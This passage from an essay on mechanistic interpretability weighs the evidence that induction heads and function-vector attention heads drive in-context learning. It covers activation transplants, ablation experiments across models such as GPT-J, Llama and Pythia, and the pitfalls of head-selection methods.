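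The test is a good way to find heads worth studying, but passing it does not establish what a head is for. Random text removes everything a head might normally respond to except repetition, so a head with a complicated job on real text may fall back on copying. According to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, four heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for picking the right name score in the top 10% on both tests. Two of them help put the name into the answer, while the other two pass information to later heads. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author also reports heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but score low as induction heads.

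### Fuzzy induction

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that "fuzzy" induction, rather than literal copying, explains most in-context learning. A literal induction head completes A B … A with B, while a fuzzy one completes A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* is similar to A and B\* is similar to B. For instance, if A and A\* are the same word in two languages, a fuzzy head could help translate a sentence word by word.

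Their best evidence was a set of heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the test on random tokens and also did something more abstract. One followed a sentence through English, French and German, with its attention moving out of sequence where the word order differed. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to the labels of earlier lines of the same type. If it had spread its attention evenly over the labels of all four types, only about a quarter would have gone there.

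A natural explanation for why one head would do both is that the induction circuit matches vectors, and earlier layers can give similar vectors to things with similar meanings. The same match-and-copy step would then work on meanings as well as exact tokens, and literal copying would be the special case where the match is perfect. Scherlis saw a little of this even in two-layer models, where the copying step sometimes promoted tokens with related meanings. If fuzzy induction is right, one well-understood idea explains a wide range of behaviour, which would be a scientific success and no reason for suspicion.

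But the evidence is thin. The researchers chose the examples by hand and wrote that they were "not yet able to prove mechanistically" that induction heads do this in general. The translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1, and they guessed that later layers had to process its output further. They did not disable these heads to see whether translation got worse.

The whole-word induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found translate words, which in one sense supports the hypothesis. But they operate independently of the token-copying heads, and only the token-copying heads are vital for repeating nonsense. The standard test uses repeated nonsense, so it may mostly identify the heads that matter less for meaning. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the whole-word heads may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning.

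The capital-city prompt is even harder to explain by fuzzy induction. "Kenya" resembles "Japan", and "Tokyo" followed "Japan", so a fuzzy induction head could copy something like "a capital city" from "Tokyo", but another part of the model would have to supply "Nairobi". Calling the whole process fuzzy induction would stretch the name to cover a retrieval step that nobody had explained by studying induction heads, and almost no few-shot result could then count against the hypothesis. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers could identify the heads by their scores on random tokens and predict that few-shot accuracy collapses without them.

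## Evidence from transplanted activations: function vectors

Training curves show when a model gets better at using its context, but not what the finished model does with a given prompt. In October 2023, two groups of researchers published a more direct test. They took activations from a run with demonstrations in the prompt, inserted them into a run without demonstrations, and found that the model often did the task anyway. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of a few attention heads, while Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied theirs directly from the residual stream.

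### Building a function vector

In a crude first test, Todd and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts. They then added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, while it processed a single new word with no demonstrations. The model gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads responsible.

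1. For a task $t$, such as naming capitals, they collect a set $P_t$ of few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly. For each head $h$, they average the vector $a_h(p)$ that the head adds at the last position:

$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

2. They corrupt prompts by shuffling the answers, so that France might go with Lima and Peru with Tokyo. The model now gives the right answer $y$ to the query less often.

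3. They run the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises:

$$\text{score}_h(\tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

4. They average each head's score over many prompts and tasks, and keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest averages. These are the function vector heads.

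5. They add up the average outputs of those heads for the task they want:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

If the model gives "Nairobi" a probability of 20% after the shuffled capitals, and 26% with one head's average in place, that head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The GPT-J heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. An induction head would attend to similar places, but not all of the ten behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens.

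The recipe scores only attention heads, so it cannot measure what the MLP blocks contribute. Like other activation patching, it also misses whatever shuffled and unshuffled prompts have in common, and shuffled prompts retain a lot of useful information. On average over six tasks, GPT-J answered 39.1% of queries correctly after shuffled demonstrations and 5.5% with no demonstrations.

### What the vector can do

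To use the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. These are the average accuracies on the same six tasks, which include capitals, antonyms and English-to-French translation:

| Model | No demonstrations | With the vector added | Shuffled demonstrations | With the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
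| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The scores count only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so the 57.5% is a share of the queries GPT-J can answer with demonstrations. The researchers report similar results without this filter. With no demonstrations, the vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 on 34 further tasks.

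The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day". With the English-to-French vector, it wrote "tous les jours". After "When you think of Netherlands," the capitals vector made it mention Amsterdam instead of tulips and windmills.

A function vector might work only by making a certain set of words more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the capitals vector into word probabilities, the top five words were all capitals, including Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. They then built artificial vectors designed only to favour the same top 100 words. The artificial capitals vector reached 58% accuracy, against 83% for the real one, so favouring likely answers is enough to get much of the accuracy on that task. The artificial antonym vector reached 5%, against 48% for the real one, so the real antonym vector must contain something about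 the relation between a word and its opposite.

The vectors can sometimes be combined by addition and subtraction. The researchers took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten demonstrations of that task, so the model was capable of more than the demonstrations brought out. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, where the combined vector scored 6% and demonstrations scored 45%.

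### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues wanted to separate working out the rule from applying it. Suppose the demonstrations are "Apple -> Red" and "Lime -> Green", and the query is "Corn". They first run the demonstrations with a dummy query, "Plum", and save the residual stream vector at the final arrow at an intermediate layer. Then they run "Corn ->" with no demonstrations and overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector. If the model answers "Yellow", the saved vector must have carried the rule, because it came from a prompt that didn't include "Corn".

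Across 18 tasks and seven models of up to 30 billion parameters, replacing the demonstrations with the vector kept around 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy. With neither, accuracy was only 10–20%.

Another experiment combined the vector for one task with demonstrations of a different task. LLaMA 7B was given demonstrations of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, which it normally did correctly 96% of the time. With the vector for "-ing" forms inserted, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the past-tense demonstrations, but apparently made little use of them. This is good evidence that on such tasks a model has extracted the rule from the demonstrations by the middle layers.

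A function vector is added to the residual stream, while a task vector replaces it, which erases any other information at that position. Researchers use these names inconsistently. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, a 2026 paper on the theory of these vectors, notes that different notions of a task vector have sometimes led to contradictory results.

### Triggering a task and learning one

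On the ladder of claims, a successful transplant is evidence that a mechanism is enough to produce a behavior with the rest of the model in place. The capitals vector doesn't contain a table of capitals, so the rest of the model still has to look up "Nairobi". Todd and colleagues found that the effect drops sharply when they add the vector in late layers, which suggests that much of the computation must still happen after the vector is added. They describe the vector as triggering a procedure and compare it to a function reference in programming, which lets a program call a function without containing its code.

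A transplant also doesn't show how the model computed the vector. Hendel and colleagues list both gaps, how the model forms the vector and how it uses it, among their limitations.

A successful transplant also doesn't show that a model can learn a new mapping this way. A model already knows translation, plurals and capitals from training, so a vector only has to select among them. With made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", the vector would have to contain the pairing between inputs and labels.

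Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give a reason to expect that one vector cannot hold just any mapping. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from the original ones. In the simplified transformers they analyse, a blended demonstration with input $\bar x$ and output $\bar y$ lets the model estimate the mapping only as

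$$W = \bar y\,\bar x^{\top}$$

Every output of this matrix lies along the direction $\bar y$. Suppose the task requires $W$ to turn $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ back into $x$. Then $x$ and $y$ are both outputs, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to $y$ gives $Wy = c^2 x$, which must equal $x$. So $c$ is 1 or −1, and the only two-way tasks such a matrix can do are copying and flipping a sign.

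They tested this on Llama-7B with prompts such as "a -> A, B -> b, c -> C, D ->", which require switching each letter's case. The model scored 100% with ten demonstrations but only 55% with the task vector, although vectors for the one-way tasks scored 91% (to upper case) and 99% (to lower case). With the two-way vector, the model usually got the letter right, but its choice of case was close to chance. Vectors still worked for copying, at 98%, and for antonyms, at 73% against 83% with demonstrations. Both results fit the prediction if an antonym is roughly a word with its sign flipped. Two-way translation is a weaker test because demonstrations also worked poorly. For English and French, accuracy was 54% with demonstrations and 35% with the vector.

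The conjecture needs some qualification in real models. In Llama-13B, the vector beat one actual demonstration in four of five task categories, with a lead of nearly 30 points on grammatical changes such as plurals. If the vector acts as a single demonstration, it is an unusually informative one, perhaps because it combines ten demonstrations. Even if the conjecture is wrong, few-shot prompting did something on the case-switching task that the transplanted vector did not.

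### Other tasks the vector misses

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a similar gap in three of Google's Gemma models. Task vectors worked well on 12 of 14 simple tasks, but not on counting the colours or counting the fruits in a list of three words. After 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy on those two tasks, and the results for function vectors were consistent with this. The researchers suggest that counting requires a model to keep track of intermediate steps, which might not fit into one position.

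When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector usually covered only the first. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the task from the residual stream. The classifiers were almost perfect on activations from formatting tokens throughout the prompt, but transplanting the activations from most of those tokens had almost no effect. Only the activation from the colon just before the answer worked reliably. Identifying a task from an activation therefore doesn't show that the model can use the task information from that position.

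Negation gives another example. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) had models find the negating word in a sentence and, as a separate task, the part of the sentence it negates. They tested only sentences that the model handled correctly after ten demonstrations. The vectors reached 80–90% accuracy at finding the negating word, but between 0 and 50% at finding what it negates, depending on the model and the answer format. The second task requires longer answers in some formats, so length rather than negation may account for part of the difficulty. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier reports that function vectors have limited effect on sentiment analysis.

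Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, looked for what a fixed vector leaves out. They write a head's output $u$, at any position after the demonstrations, as

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the head would output if it ignored the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention that falls elsewhere, and $b$ is what it copies from the demonstrations. If 30% of a head's attention goes to the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.7. A function vector supplies something like $b$, at one position in one layer. Xiong and colleagues instead replay average values of both $w$ and $b$ across all layers and positions. On eight tasks, from translation to mathematics problems, this did better overall than function vectors and task vectors, which failed on complex reasoning. The equation holds exactly for any head reading any text, so it does not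 explain how demonstrations teach a task. But the comparison suggests that demonstrations change more of the computation than one added vector can reproduce.

### How demonstrations combine

More recent work has begun to fill in how models compute function vectors. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate vector for each demonstration by letting the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. They then tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum:

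$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on a demonstration's position in the prompt and are the same for all prompts in a batch. The weighted sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance in the full vectors on average, and injecting it restored most of the accuracy that injecting the full vector restored.

Some of this follows from the design of attention, because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. It is less obvious that one set of weights would work for many prompts, or that the sum would still hold when demonstrations influence one another.

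The demonstrations in a prompt influence one another. In a past-tense task, "cut -> cut" is ambiguous because it could also be an example of copying, while "go -> went" is not. Wang and colleagues gave models prompts in which about a third of the demonstrations were unambiguous. In one past-tense test, the function vector heads gave the unambiguous demonstrations 61% of their attention. When the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations, that share fell to 32%, about what an even spread would give.

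The researchers then combined the attention weights from one kind of run with the copied content from the other. The normal run's attention weights improved the vector more consistently than its content, which sometimes made the vector worse. So the demonstrations' influence on one another seems to improve the vector mainly by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to.

On most of the ambiguous tasks, the demonstrations influenced which examples received attention more than the query did. This is more consistent with the model inferring the task than with it searching for the demonstration most similar to the query. The evidence comes from simple word-to-word tasks, and the researchers note that their conclusions depend on the function vector method.

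### Causing an answer and encoding a concept

The antonym vector varies with the format of the prompt, so it does not seem to be the model's general concept of an antonym. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple choice. In models with up to 72 billion parameters, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across formats, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Vectors for different relations in the same format were often more alike than vectors for the same relation in different formats.

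The researchers then searched for heads that did encode the relation regardless of format. They compared each head's outputs across all pairs of 1,050 prompts and scored the head by whether pairs with the same relation had more similar outputs than pairs with different relations. They called the summed output of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector. In each of the four models, at most four heads were in both the top 20 by this score and the top 20 by causal effect.

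The comparison used prompts that mixed antonym demonstrations with English-to-French ones. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured a French translation. An antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts mainly made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

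However, concept vectors had very little effect on prompts with no demonstrations. They could strengthen a task already in the prompt but not start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest either that the concept heads detect a task and the function vector heads carry it out, or that the concept heads are a backup that normally does little.

Todd and colleagues tested their vectors in 20 other prompt layouts and found that they transferred fairly well, with 40% accuracy and no demonstrations. That result still holds, but all the layouts were variations on input-output pairs. A function vector seems to encode something closer to "give an antonym in this format" than "antonym". Activation patching finds the heads that change the answer, which need not be the ones that represent the task most abstractly.

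### A rule with nothing to look up

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, injected function vectors for a task that involves no stored facts. Each demonstration has three arbitrary words in either an ABA pattern, where the third word repeats the first, or an ABB pattern, where it repeats the second. The model reads the first two words of a new triple and must supply the third.

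Yukang Yang and colleagues described a three-stage circuit for this task in 2025. One group of heads turns the words into abstract variables, a second predicts which variable comes next, and a third retrieves the word that variable refers to. Wessel later injected a function vector into Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, and disabled the second or third group.

| Condition, with no demonstrations | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
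|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, prediction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 29% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector could replace the prediction heads fully for ABB and partly for ABA, but it had little effect without the retrieval heads. This is direct evidence that a function vector works by providing input to later parts of the model. If a paper reported only the rise from 1% to 86%, readers could easily credit the vector alone for a result that also depended on the retrieval heads.

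Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results. At its natural strength, it raised ABA accuracy only from 1% to 2%, and at 100 times that strength accuracy fell back to 21.5%. The random vector rules out the possibility that any large disturbance would have the same effect. Even so, the amplified result shows only that the model can respond to the vector, not that the vector plays the same role at its usual strength. Transplanting the original head outputs from a ten-demonstration prompt, without amplification, brought ABA accuracy to 56% and may be the more realistic test.

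### Are function vectors getting too much credit?

The initial evidence for function vectors was stronger than the evidence for induction heads in large models. Todd and colleagues intervened directly in models with up to 70 billion parameters, on about 40 tasks. They wrote that function vectors are "not yet a complete accounting" of in-context learning. Hendel and colleagues went further and concluded that in-context learning works by "compressing a given training set into a single task vector", though they acknowledge in their limitations section that complex tasks may need more than one.

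Some later papers drop the qualifications. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) says that the transplants, together with experiments that disable heads, "establish function vectors as the primary carriers of task structure". The transplants show that a vector is enough to trigger many simple tasks, and disabling heads shows that certain heads matter. Neither result shows that the vector carries most of what demonstrations convey, and the results on case-switching, counting and negation suggest that for some tasks it does not. Xiong and colleagues describe few-shot learning as "driven primarily by function vector heads", but in the same paper fixed vectors fail on reasoning problems. Both can be true because a head can do more than its average output captures, but a reader could easily miss the difference between the heads and the fixed vectors.

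So there are early signs of overattribution, though milder than with induction heads. Researchers have been quick to publish the failures, and most of the tests that exposed them use the same transplant method. The greater risk may be in how researchers choose the heads. Yin and Steinhardt use the score of Todd and colleagues, averaged over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, so a function vector head is by definition one that helps a model answer few-shot prompts. Induction heads are instead chosen by what they do with repeated random tokens. This difference probably gives function vector heads an advantage in any comparison based on few-shot accuracy. The set of function vector heads is also mixed, since Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, finds that some candidate heads suppress the right answer.

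## Evidence from removing attention heads

Transplanting an activation can show that it is enough to trigger a task, but not that the model relies on it when given real demonstrations. To test this, researchers remove attention heads and measure what the model can no longer do. Early experiments seemed to confirm that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models, but a later comparison favoured function vector heads.

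### Support for induction heads in larger models

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Testing every head separately would have taken too much computing, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,a_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

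Here $a_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the model's loss on the right answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output were set to zero. The researchers then removed heads in batches, starting with the least important. Average accuracy on 14 language tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, barely changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

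The important heads tended to be the ones that score well on prefix matching, the standard test for induction heads. When the least important 20% of heads were removed, the model kept most of its total prefix-matching score, and the total fell steeply only after 40% were removed. But this is a correlation, since Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads themselves. Their importance scores also do little to isolate the use of demonstrations, since many of these heads apparently help the model answer the question whether or not it has seen examples. The ranking of heads with five demonstrations had a correlation of 0.41 with the ranking for one demonstration and 0.37 with the ranking for none.

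Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages over ordinary text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

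Their main tasks use made-up labels. In one, a string of four letters is "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". These are the accuracies of Llama-3-8B with ten demonstrations, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task | Full model | 1% random heads removed | 1% induction heads removed | 3% induction heads removed |
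|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters (X H X H) | 91.3% | 85.9% | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Repeated letter (V D D D) | 91.5% | 86.5% | 67.9% | 52.9% |
| Mirrored letters (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 74.6% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 99.3% | 96.2% | 69.4% |

Removing about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads lowered its accuracy by up to 31.6 points. Accuracy on the word pairs held up after that removal, but fell by 30 points after the removal of 3% of the heads. The prompt for "mango shark" contained no other pairing of mango with an animal, so the model had to match words by category. The drop on word pairs is therefore some of the best evidence for fuzzy induction. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern with smaller losses. Its accuracy on alternating letters fell from 88.1% to 73.4% without the top 1% of induction heads, and to 86.9% when random heads were removed instead.

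The researchers also tested established datasets, measuring how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over none. On SUBJ, which involves telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads with the highest induction scores cut the improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, removing the high-scoring heads cut the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with ten demonstrations than with none. ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, was the exception.

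Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their induction pattern, by stopping each token from attending to the tokens that followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In Llama-3-8B, this hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B it hurt more, perhaps because a head that cannot attend to its usual positions outputs something misleading instead of nothing. The experiment links the loss to where these heads attend, but it does not isolate induction. Each label follows a colon, so the block also stops the final colon from attending to the labels in the demonstrations. Function vector heads attend mainly to those labels too, so the block would have disabled either kind of head.

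These results show that Llama-3-8B needs its high-scoring heads for the letter tasks, because its accuracy without them is close to chance. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that removing one component cannot show whether it is the only one that has such a role.

### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models: seven from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They scored every head for both behaviours and took the top 2% on each score to represent that type.

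Induction heads and function vector heads were nearly separate groups. In seven models they shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Function vector heads were in slightly deeper layers on average. But the two scores were related. In most models, the typical function vector head was at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked about as high for function vectors.

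This correlation can make an ablation misleading. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads. A function vector head at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction ranks between about 50th and 100th by induction score. Removing the top 20 heads by that score would leave it in place, but removing the top 100 would probably remove it, along with many of the other function vector heads. The experimenter would then attribute the damage to the loss of induction heads.

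Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran two versions of the experiment. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. In the first version, they removed heads purely by rank. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. The two effects converged as more heads were removed, as would happen if the two lists increasingly overlapped.

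In the second version, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads while removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads while removing function vector heads. Removing induction heads now lowered accuracy only a little, and in models above 1 billion parameters about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Zeroing the heads' outputs or substituting those of other heads gave similar results, so the choice of replacement does not seem to matter much.

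Yin and Steinhardt conclude that earlier studies credited induction heads in general with effects that came from a subset that also behave like function vector heads. That may partly explain the difference in results, but the tasks also differ. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks come from the suite of Todd and colleagues, which includes many mappings that a model learns in training, such as capitals and translation. In Crosbie and Shutova's letter tasks, the model could infer the meaning of "Foo" only from the prompt. They also scored the model only on which label it gave the higher probability, so limiting its answers to "Foo" or "Bar" did not raise its score. An accuracy near 50% therefore means that the model could no longer match strings to labels.

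This is hard to reconcile with *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025). The paper reports that, on classification datasets such as film reviews, the induction heads of Llama-3-8B overlap mostly with heads that push the output towards the set of possible labels, and much less with heads that favour the correct one. Induction heads may do different jobs on different tasks, and could be necessary for learning a new pairing but not for recalling an old one. Researchers could test this by repeating the letter tasks while leaving the function vector heads in place.

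### Which measure favours which head

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the second version of the experiment in three models, each as deep as a standard 3-billion-parameter model. The first was an ordinary transformer, the second started with four layers and grew by copying them during training, and the third ran one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. The replication is useful because the models and their training data were new.

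The researchers also plotted how much the loss rose at each position in a text after removing 9% of heads. Removing function vector heads raised the loss by a fairly steady amount after the first few tokens. Removing induction heads raised it only slightly early in the text, but the increase grew with position. In the ordinary model, this increase never exceeded the one from removing function vector heads.

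The token-loss difference largely misses damage that is similar at early and late tokens. Suppose removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.30 at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing another raises it by 0.05 at the 50th and 0.20 at the 500th. The difference between the two positions doesn't change in the first case and shrinks by 0.15 in the second. By this measure only the second group matters, although removing the first did more damage at both positions. So if removing induction heads shrinks the token-loss difference more than removing other heads, induction heads are not necessarily more important for predicting late tokens. They may only be the heads whose importance grows with position in the context.

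The balance also depends on how engineers build the model. When Kapl and colleagues removed many induction heads but kept the function vector heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary model. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that had formed before the first round of copying. A result from Pythia or GPT-2 may therefore not apply to a model with a different training history, even one of the same size.

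### Heads that change jobs during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight snapshots of training in each of the seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads were present by about step 1,000 out of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and continued to strengthen until the end. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores, some as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

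Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. In the first, a model learns induction early, and this simpler mechanism makes it easier to learn the more effective function vector mechanism, which then replaces induction in some heads. This would explain why induction heads turn into function vector heads but not the reverse, and why the remaining induction heads matter so little for few-shot accuracy. It does not explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

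Under the second conjecture, function vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because they now divide their attention among several jobs. But if induction were essential, function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less. Removing those heads still did substantial harm, which Yin and Steinhardt regard as a serious problem for the conjecture.

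I would add a third possibility, that some of what looks like a change in what a head does is actually a change elsewhere in the model. A head gets a high function vector score only if the rest of the model responds to its output. A head might write useful task information at step 1,000 and still score close to zero because later layers have not yet learned to use it.

The timing also suggests that induction heads deserve some credit. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time they appeared, well before function vector scores began to rise. Something other than fully developed function vector heads must have produced this early improvement, and induction heads are an obvious candidate. Experiments that suppress copying during training can test whether induction heads have to come first.

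### Did the choice of heads decide the winner?

The function vector score is higher for heads that help with few-shot prompts, so judging both groups on few-shot prompts somewhat favors the heads chosen by that score over those chosen by a less direct measure.

Yin and Steinhardt sensibly used 26 of the 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues to score heads and kept the other 11 for the ablations, so that a head useful only on the scoring tasks would not look important in the results. They also added eight new test tasks, but four of these are variations on tasks in the same suite, so 15 of the 19 test tasks are closely related to the selection tasks. The other four test whether a model can keep track of which things in a prompt go together. All 19 use the same arrangement of ten worked pairs and a query. Holding out tasks protects against heads that are useful for only one mapping, but it doesn't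 remove the advantage of having been selected for usefulness in few-shot prompts generally.

Sparing the function vector heads has a similar weakness. Researchers protect the heads that help most with few-shot tasks, then test whether the remaining induction heads help with those tasks. If a head is both an induction head and a function vector head, this procedure excludes it from the induction group, even if induction is the reason it helps. This can't explain all the results, though. In the seven models with no overlap, sparing function vector heads makes no difference when researchers remove only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so the problem arises only with larger removals.

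The comparison is still informative. A head could restore an answer in the selection test even if removing it would not lower accuracy. The disputed claim was also that heads identified by the random-token test account for most in-context learning. If so, removing them should greatly reduce few-shot accuracy, whatever researchers think of function vectors. In the larger models, removing them while keeping the function vector heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did.

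The positive half of the conclusion is less secure. Yang, Cho and Inoue point out that ablation measures how much a head matters, not how it works. They also describe function vector heads as those "whose ablation most harms ground-truth label logits", meaning the model's scores for the right answer. If that were the definition, the finding that removing these heads hurts most would be circular. The actual score avoids this problem by using activation patching, but it also measures a head's effect without showing how the head produces it.

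Some of Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that the name covers more than one thing. They built function vectors from the selected heads in each model and added them to prompts with shuffled labels. This recovered most of the normal accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B. Removing the selected heads still hurt performance in that model, so the heads apparently do something there that the summed vector doesn't capture. Llama 2 had very low function vector scores overall, so its top 2% of heads score high only relative to its other heads. The scores did not rise with model size, although the gap between the effects of the two ablations did.

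The term "function vector head" names a mechanism only when researchers have also shown what the heads' output does. In other cases, it means something closer to "a head that matters in few-shot prompts". Saying that such heads drive in-context learning is then a much weaker explanation than it sounds, because it doesn't identify what their output does.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues avoided much of the selection problem by choosing both groups of heads the same way, through activation patching on copying tasks. To find heads that copy single tokens, they patched one head at a time and checked whether a random token from earlier in the prompt became more likely. To find heads that copy whole words, they used words that the model splits into pieces, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head just before the word began and checked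 whether the word's second piece became more likely later. A head that passes this test seems to carry the whole word. Few heads scored near the top on both tests.

They then gave models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which might repeat the words, translate them or give their opposites. In Llama 2 7B, the results divided cleanly:

| Task | Token-copying heads removed | Word-copying heads removed |
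|---|---|---|
| Repeating nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Repeating English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Large drop |

The middle column gives a different kind of support for Yin and Steinhardt. Token-copying heads are close to the standard definition of induction heads, and researchers chose them here for their causal effect, yet the model could translate without them. The last column supports a broader idea of induction, since the word-copying heads also find something in the prompt and copy it.

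Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. The effects of removing token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B, which Yin and Steinhardt also studied. The separation was also weaker in Llama 2 with only single-token words, so token-copying heads may help with meaning for such words.

Function vector heads are a third component. Feucht and colleagues patched activations from one translation prompt into another. Patching word-copying heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one made the model give the Spanish prompt's word, but in Chinese. Patching function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed only the output language, to English. For translation, at least, the function vector heads carry the task and the word-copying heads carry the content. Removing either group damages the result, and it makes little sense to credit the translation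 to just one of them.

Even this division is not perfect, because in both Llama models the head with the highest score for copying words also had the highest function vector score by a large margin.

### Two heads that can do the same job

Llama 2 could still repeat English words after removing either group of attention heads alone, probably because each group is sufficient for the task. Testing one group at a time therefore makes both look unnecessary.

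Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of a cause that ablation relies on. Under that definition, from the philosopher David Lewis, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. When two causes are each sufficient for an effect, the effect still happens if only one is removed, so testing them one at a time misses both.

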